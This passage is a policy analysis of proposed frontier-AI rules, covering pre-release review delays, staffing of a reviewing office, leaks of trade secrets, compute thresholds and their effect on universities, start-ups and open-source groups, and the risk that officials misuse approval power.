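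A compulsory wait would cost a lab far more than filling in the forms. Suppose the new model would raise Alder's revenue by a fifth, or about $1.1 million a day. Alder would lose about $33 million in sales by waiting 30 days, and about $49 million by waiting 45. If a competitor is three months behind, roughly the gap between the best closed and open-weight models, a 30-day wait would also use up a third of Alder's lead, and a 45-day wait half.

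The 30-day wait shortens Alder's lead only over competitors that don't have to wait. If an American rival three months behind must also wait 30 days, Alder will still reach the market three months before it. A Chinese lab that can publish at once gains 30 days on Alder. American developers of open-weight models may suffer most, because they compete directly with free Chinese models.

A lab can avoid some of the delay by submitting its model early. Alder finished training in May and planned to launch in November, so a review that began in July would not have delayed the launch. However, officials would have tested an unfinished version and might have needed to repeat some tests. A lab that normally launches three weeks after training does not have months available for review before its launch.

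Review would also delay updates. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that new versions often fix faults. If Alder discovered that criminals could get around its safeguards, a 30-day wait before the repair would make the public less safe. An exemption for urgent repairs would help, but officials would need a way to stop labs from passing off new features as repairs.

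Delay is also central to Castro's case against pre-approval, published by the Center for Data Innovation in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had just said the administration was considering a rule that models be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro replied that labs develop models in months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. The aircraft figure is a poor guide to a review that ends automatically after 30 days, but it is more relevant to Hassett's idea, because a lab asked to prove a general-purpose model safe would not know when it had done enough.

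A fixed deadline could limit delays, depending on when the clock starts. Under the 2024 proposal, a company would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify it. Officials could therefore wait 51 days for a full set of answers, not counting the time they need to read them. If a review used the same steps and its clock started only once the file was complete, a "30-day" review could take nearly three months. Legislators could instead start the clock when the lab first submits the model and allow officials one short extension, but officials might then reject a weak application instead of asking another question.

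### How many reviewers?

The size of the reviewing office depends mostly on what it reviews. On average,

items in hand = arrivals per day × days each review takes

If labs submit 20 models a year and each review takes 30 days, the office would have an average of about 1.6 models under review at a time (20 × 30 ÷ 365). With ten testers per model, that would occupy about 16 people on average. The office would need some spare capacity because labs don't space out their launches. If submissions arrived at random, an office that could test three models at once would have four or more to test on about one day in 12. Real launches tend to cluster, so the office would exceed its capacity more often than that.

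Reviewing papers would take much more work. If researchers submitted 1,000 papers a month and each review took two weeks, the office would have about 460 under review at any time. If two people each spent four hours reading every paper, the office would need 50 full-time readers, which is more people than work in the EU's whole AI safety unit. Each reader would have to know enough about training frontier models to recognise an important new method.

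A small shortage of readers would soon cause long delays. If the office could handle only 900 papers a month, it would have a backlog of 1,200 after a year, and each new paper would wait about 40 extra days. If software cleared 95 percent of papers immediately, the readers would have only about 23 to review at any one time, but a dangerous paper that the software missed would be published without human review.

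The government struggles to hire qualified people. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, blames slow hiring, uncompetitive pay, jobs with little prestige and diversity policies. It suggests higher salaries, more flexible hiring and a "Tech Force Reserve" of experts who would help the government without giving up their private careers. A reserve could supply testers quickly when several models were submitted at once. But many of the best candidates work at the labs under review or own shares in them, and an expert with no ties to any lab may know less about the newest models.

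Fees from labs could pay for better salaries. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers and work faster. Guha and colleagues cite a median review time of 2.8 years for drug applications from 1986 to 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. Some researchers think the agency saved part of that time by accepting weaker evidence. An office that depends on labs' fees could face the same pressure to approve models quickly.

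### Trade secrets and personal data

Labs would also bear the risk that their secrets leak. New York's disclosure statement contains few secrets, but a full register would bring together the training plans, computing sites and security arrangements of every leading lab. A spy could then get all this information by breaking into one government office instead of each company.

In 2024 the Commerce Department called the information it wanted from companies "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Yet companies would have sent their first notices by email, and even a short notice that a company plans a huge training run in the next six months would be valuable to its competitors.

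Hackers could steal the records these schemes collect, as they have stolen records from other government systems. In 2016, hackers broke into the database where American listed companies file their accounts, and traders used the stolen figures before the companies published them. A year earlier, the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency. A register of AI researchers would hold similar records on a smaller group, but one of unusual interest to foreign intelligence services, which could use it to find a researcher with debts or with relatives they could threaten. The researcher would bear that risk, though the lab and the government would have decided to create the record.

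A competitor may be able to get a lab's filings through a public-records request, without hacking anything. Guha and colleagues describe how companies have largely turned the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, into a tool for legal corporate espionage. New York exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public-records law, and the office must limit which of its staff can see reports on internal use. But the exemption does not mention the disclosure statement. Anyone could therefore request the list of Alder's owners, and the state would have to rely on a more general exception to refuse.

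Redaction protects secrets in published documents. A New York lab must describe what kind of information it has removed and why. But the lab decides what to remove, and a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph describes a training method or an embarrassing test result. Giving officials the full text solves that problem but creates more copies that could be stolen. Under the federal bill, the private bodies that assess very large developers would also see unredacted material, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

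The information is safest if officials never collect it. They could inspect training records at Alder's offices and take away only their own conclusions. The register could list the 14 Alder employees who can copy the weights by code number, while Alder kept the names and supplied one when an investigator needed it. Both arrangements make officials more dependent on Alder, which could alter its records before a visit or lose the list of names. They would suit routine supervision better than an investigation of a lab that officials already distrust.

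### Universities, start-ups and open-source groups

The computing threshold largely determines whether smaller organisations have to comply. The table shows the estimated cost of renting chips for a training run at each of four thresholds, assuming that a chip capable of 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent of that speed. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot to these costs.

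| Threshold | Where it appears | Chip rental for one run | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^26 operations** | US state laws and the FRONTIER Act | $140 million | The largest companies and a few very well-funded start-ups |
| **10^25** | EU AI Act | $14 million | Many more start-ups |
| **10^24** | MIRI's draft treaty, as a ban | $1.4 million | Large university projects |
| **10^23** | President Biden's 2023 order, for biological models | $140,000 | Ordinary research groups with a good grant |

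The Commerce Department said in 2024 that its threshold of 10^26 operations was above all or virtually all models then in use. Several labs have since passed it, and more will as chips get cheaper. The threshold will therefore cover more organisations each year unless officials raise it.

Universities are mostly safe from the American laws because they can't afford the training runs those laws cover. The 2024 proposal had no exemption for them, and its definition of a company could include academic institutions. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, but not a Massachusetts university that offers a frontier model in New York. The exemption matters because a large university can easily have more than $500 million in revenue. Compulsory paper review would hurt universities much more, because a two-week wait can make a doctoral student miss a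 conference deadline, and the next suitable conference may be months away.

A compliance cost that doesn't shrink with company size would burden start-ups most. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, Alder would spend 0.25 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 25 percent. New York avoids this by exempting smaller developers from the register, the safety framework and the office's costs. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a big company can't qualify for the exemption by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

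A size threshold is weak because revenue is a poor guide to danger. Guha and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT. The federal bill's spending test would cover some such companies, but neither it nor a revenue test would cover a small company that had stolen a large company's model weights.

Registration forms suit open-source groups poorly. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objected that such projects don't follow the usual models of ownership. The Commerce Department wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights, but for an open-weight model that would be everyone who has downloaded it. A volunteer project may also have no office, lawyer or budget for fees. New York's law defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, so volunteers would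 have to comply if they managed to train a frontier model.

A lower threshold could also overwhelm the regulator. Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models in 2023, and if only 1 percent had needed to register, officials would have had to check 1,200 files. Guha and colleagues add that much of what the public knows about large models comes from researchers who study open ones. A register that discouraged those researchers could leave the government knowing less than before. Exempting noncommercial research would protect these researchers, but it would also exempt a university group that published a dangerous model for free.

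### Do the rules fit the harm?

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, make the broader criticism that proposals for AI regulation often aim at the wrong target or promise conflicting goals. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had written the proposal for a national register with Hadfield and O'Reilly a few months earlier, so this isn't simply an argument against regulation. The table gives an example of the problem for each of the four methods they examine.

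| Method | Where it can miss the harm | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure** | Readers learn what data a model was trained on, which may reveal little about how it behaves | Report test results and harmful incidents, and let someone check them |
| **Registration** | Size or computing decides who registers, while small models keep improving | Connect the register to a decision that officials have to make |
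| **Licensing** | Officials must set a standard before anyone knows all the ways people will use the model | Try the rules out on a few products first |
| **Auditing** | Auditors have no agreed standard and may depend on the company for work | Set common standards and supervise the auditors |

A New York City law required companies to audit their hiring software for bias starting in January 2023, before anyone had agreed on a standard for the audits. The city delayed enforcement twice because so many people asked what an audit had to include, and companies still disagreed about parts of the final rule. The FRONTIER Act's annual safety audits could face the same problem, and catastrophic risk is harder to measure than the share of applicants from each group who get an interview.

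The authors' main example of a mismatch was biological weapons. In late 2023, they argued that language models might add little to what anyone could find in a library, so governments might do better to control laboratories and materials. Controlling materials is still worthwhile, but models have become far more capable since then. The argument also applies poorly to hacking, because the model can carry out the attack itself and the attacker needs no laboratory. Castro accepts that these cybersecurity concerns are legitimate, but thinks insecure software is the deeper problem and wants governments to fix it.

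A register can help officials handle incidents even if it doesn't directly prevent them. Guha and colleagues note that officials who receive two incident reports need to know whether they concern the same system. Officials could check this against a list of registered models. New York's register lists only companies, so officials there would have to ask the companies.

### Would large companies gain?

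Rules that burden every company can help those best able to comply. Guha and colleagues worry especially about licensing, and cite a finding that American states where doctors' groups spend more on politics are more likely to require licences in health care. They also cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of licensing alone, because it includes years of research and the cost of drugs that failed.

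The American AI laws place their heaviest duties on the largest companies, but a big lab can still gain an advantage from regulation. It can afford to help write the rules, as Anthropic did with its draft bill, and it can advertise that its model passed a government review. If approval took longer for unfamiliar companies, a start-up could run out of money while it waited. Free government testing and the same deadline for everyone would reduce these advantages, but start-ups would still have less money to spend on lobbying.

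Public disclosure could weaken competition even among the largest labs. In a study of petrol stations that Guha and colleagues cite, a rule requiring stations to disclose their prices weakened competition because owners could see what their rivals charged. If every lab had to announce its training runs, each would know when no rival was about to overtake it. The labs might then be less hurried and more careful, which many supporters of registration would welcome, but customers could pay more and wait longer for better models. Confidential filing would prevent this, but it would also keep the information from the public.

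### Could officials misuse their power?

A government that can delay a product can use that power to punish the company that makes it. Castro's example is the dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, over how the military could use Anthropic's models. If officials had also been able to delay the company's next release, Anthropic would have had much more to lose by refusing. Castro expects that, under pre-approval, labs would compete less on the quality of their work and more on their standing with regulators.

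Castro would rather give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with the labs. Most large developers already cooperate, so this would be quick and cheap. It would do nothing about a lab that refused, and CAISI would have to hire from the same small group of experts as a licensing office. Castro also admits that voluntary arrangements can hide government pressure, because many labs have government contracts that officials could use to influence a release.

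Weeks later, in June, the administration got two Anthropic models taken offline and decided which customers could use an OpenAI model, all without a pre-approval law. Those events support Castro's distrust of officials, but they also weaken the case for leaving the process informal. A law could set criteria and a deadline, and require written reasons for every refusal.

Appeals would be only a partial remedy because they take time. If a court took 60 days to overturn a refusal, Alder would win the case but lose two thirds of a three-month lead. A law could require judges to rule within two weeks and leave the initial review to officials the president can't easily dismiss, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect such officials from dismissal.

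Favouritism is harder to correct than punishment, because a lab whose model passes review in three days has no reason to complain, and its rivals may never find out. The reviewing office could publish how long each review took and for which lab. If one lab's models regularly passed in a week while similar ones took the full 30 days, reporters and legislators could ask why. Officials could still have a good reason they couldn't disclose, such as a classified test result.
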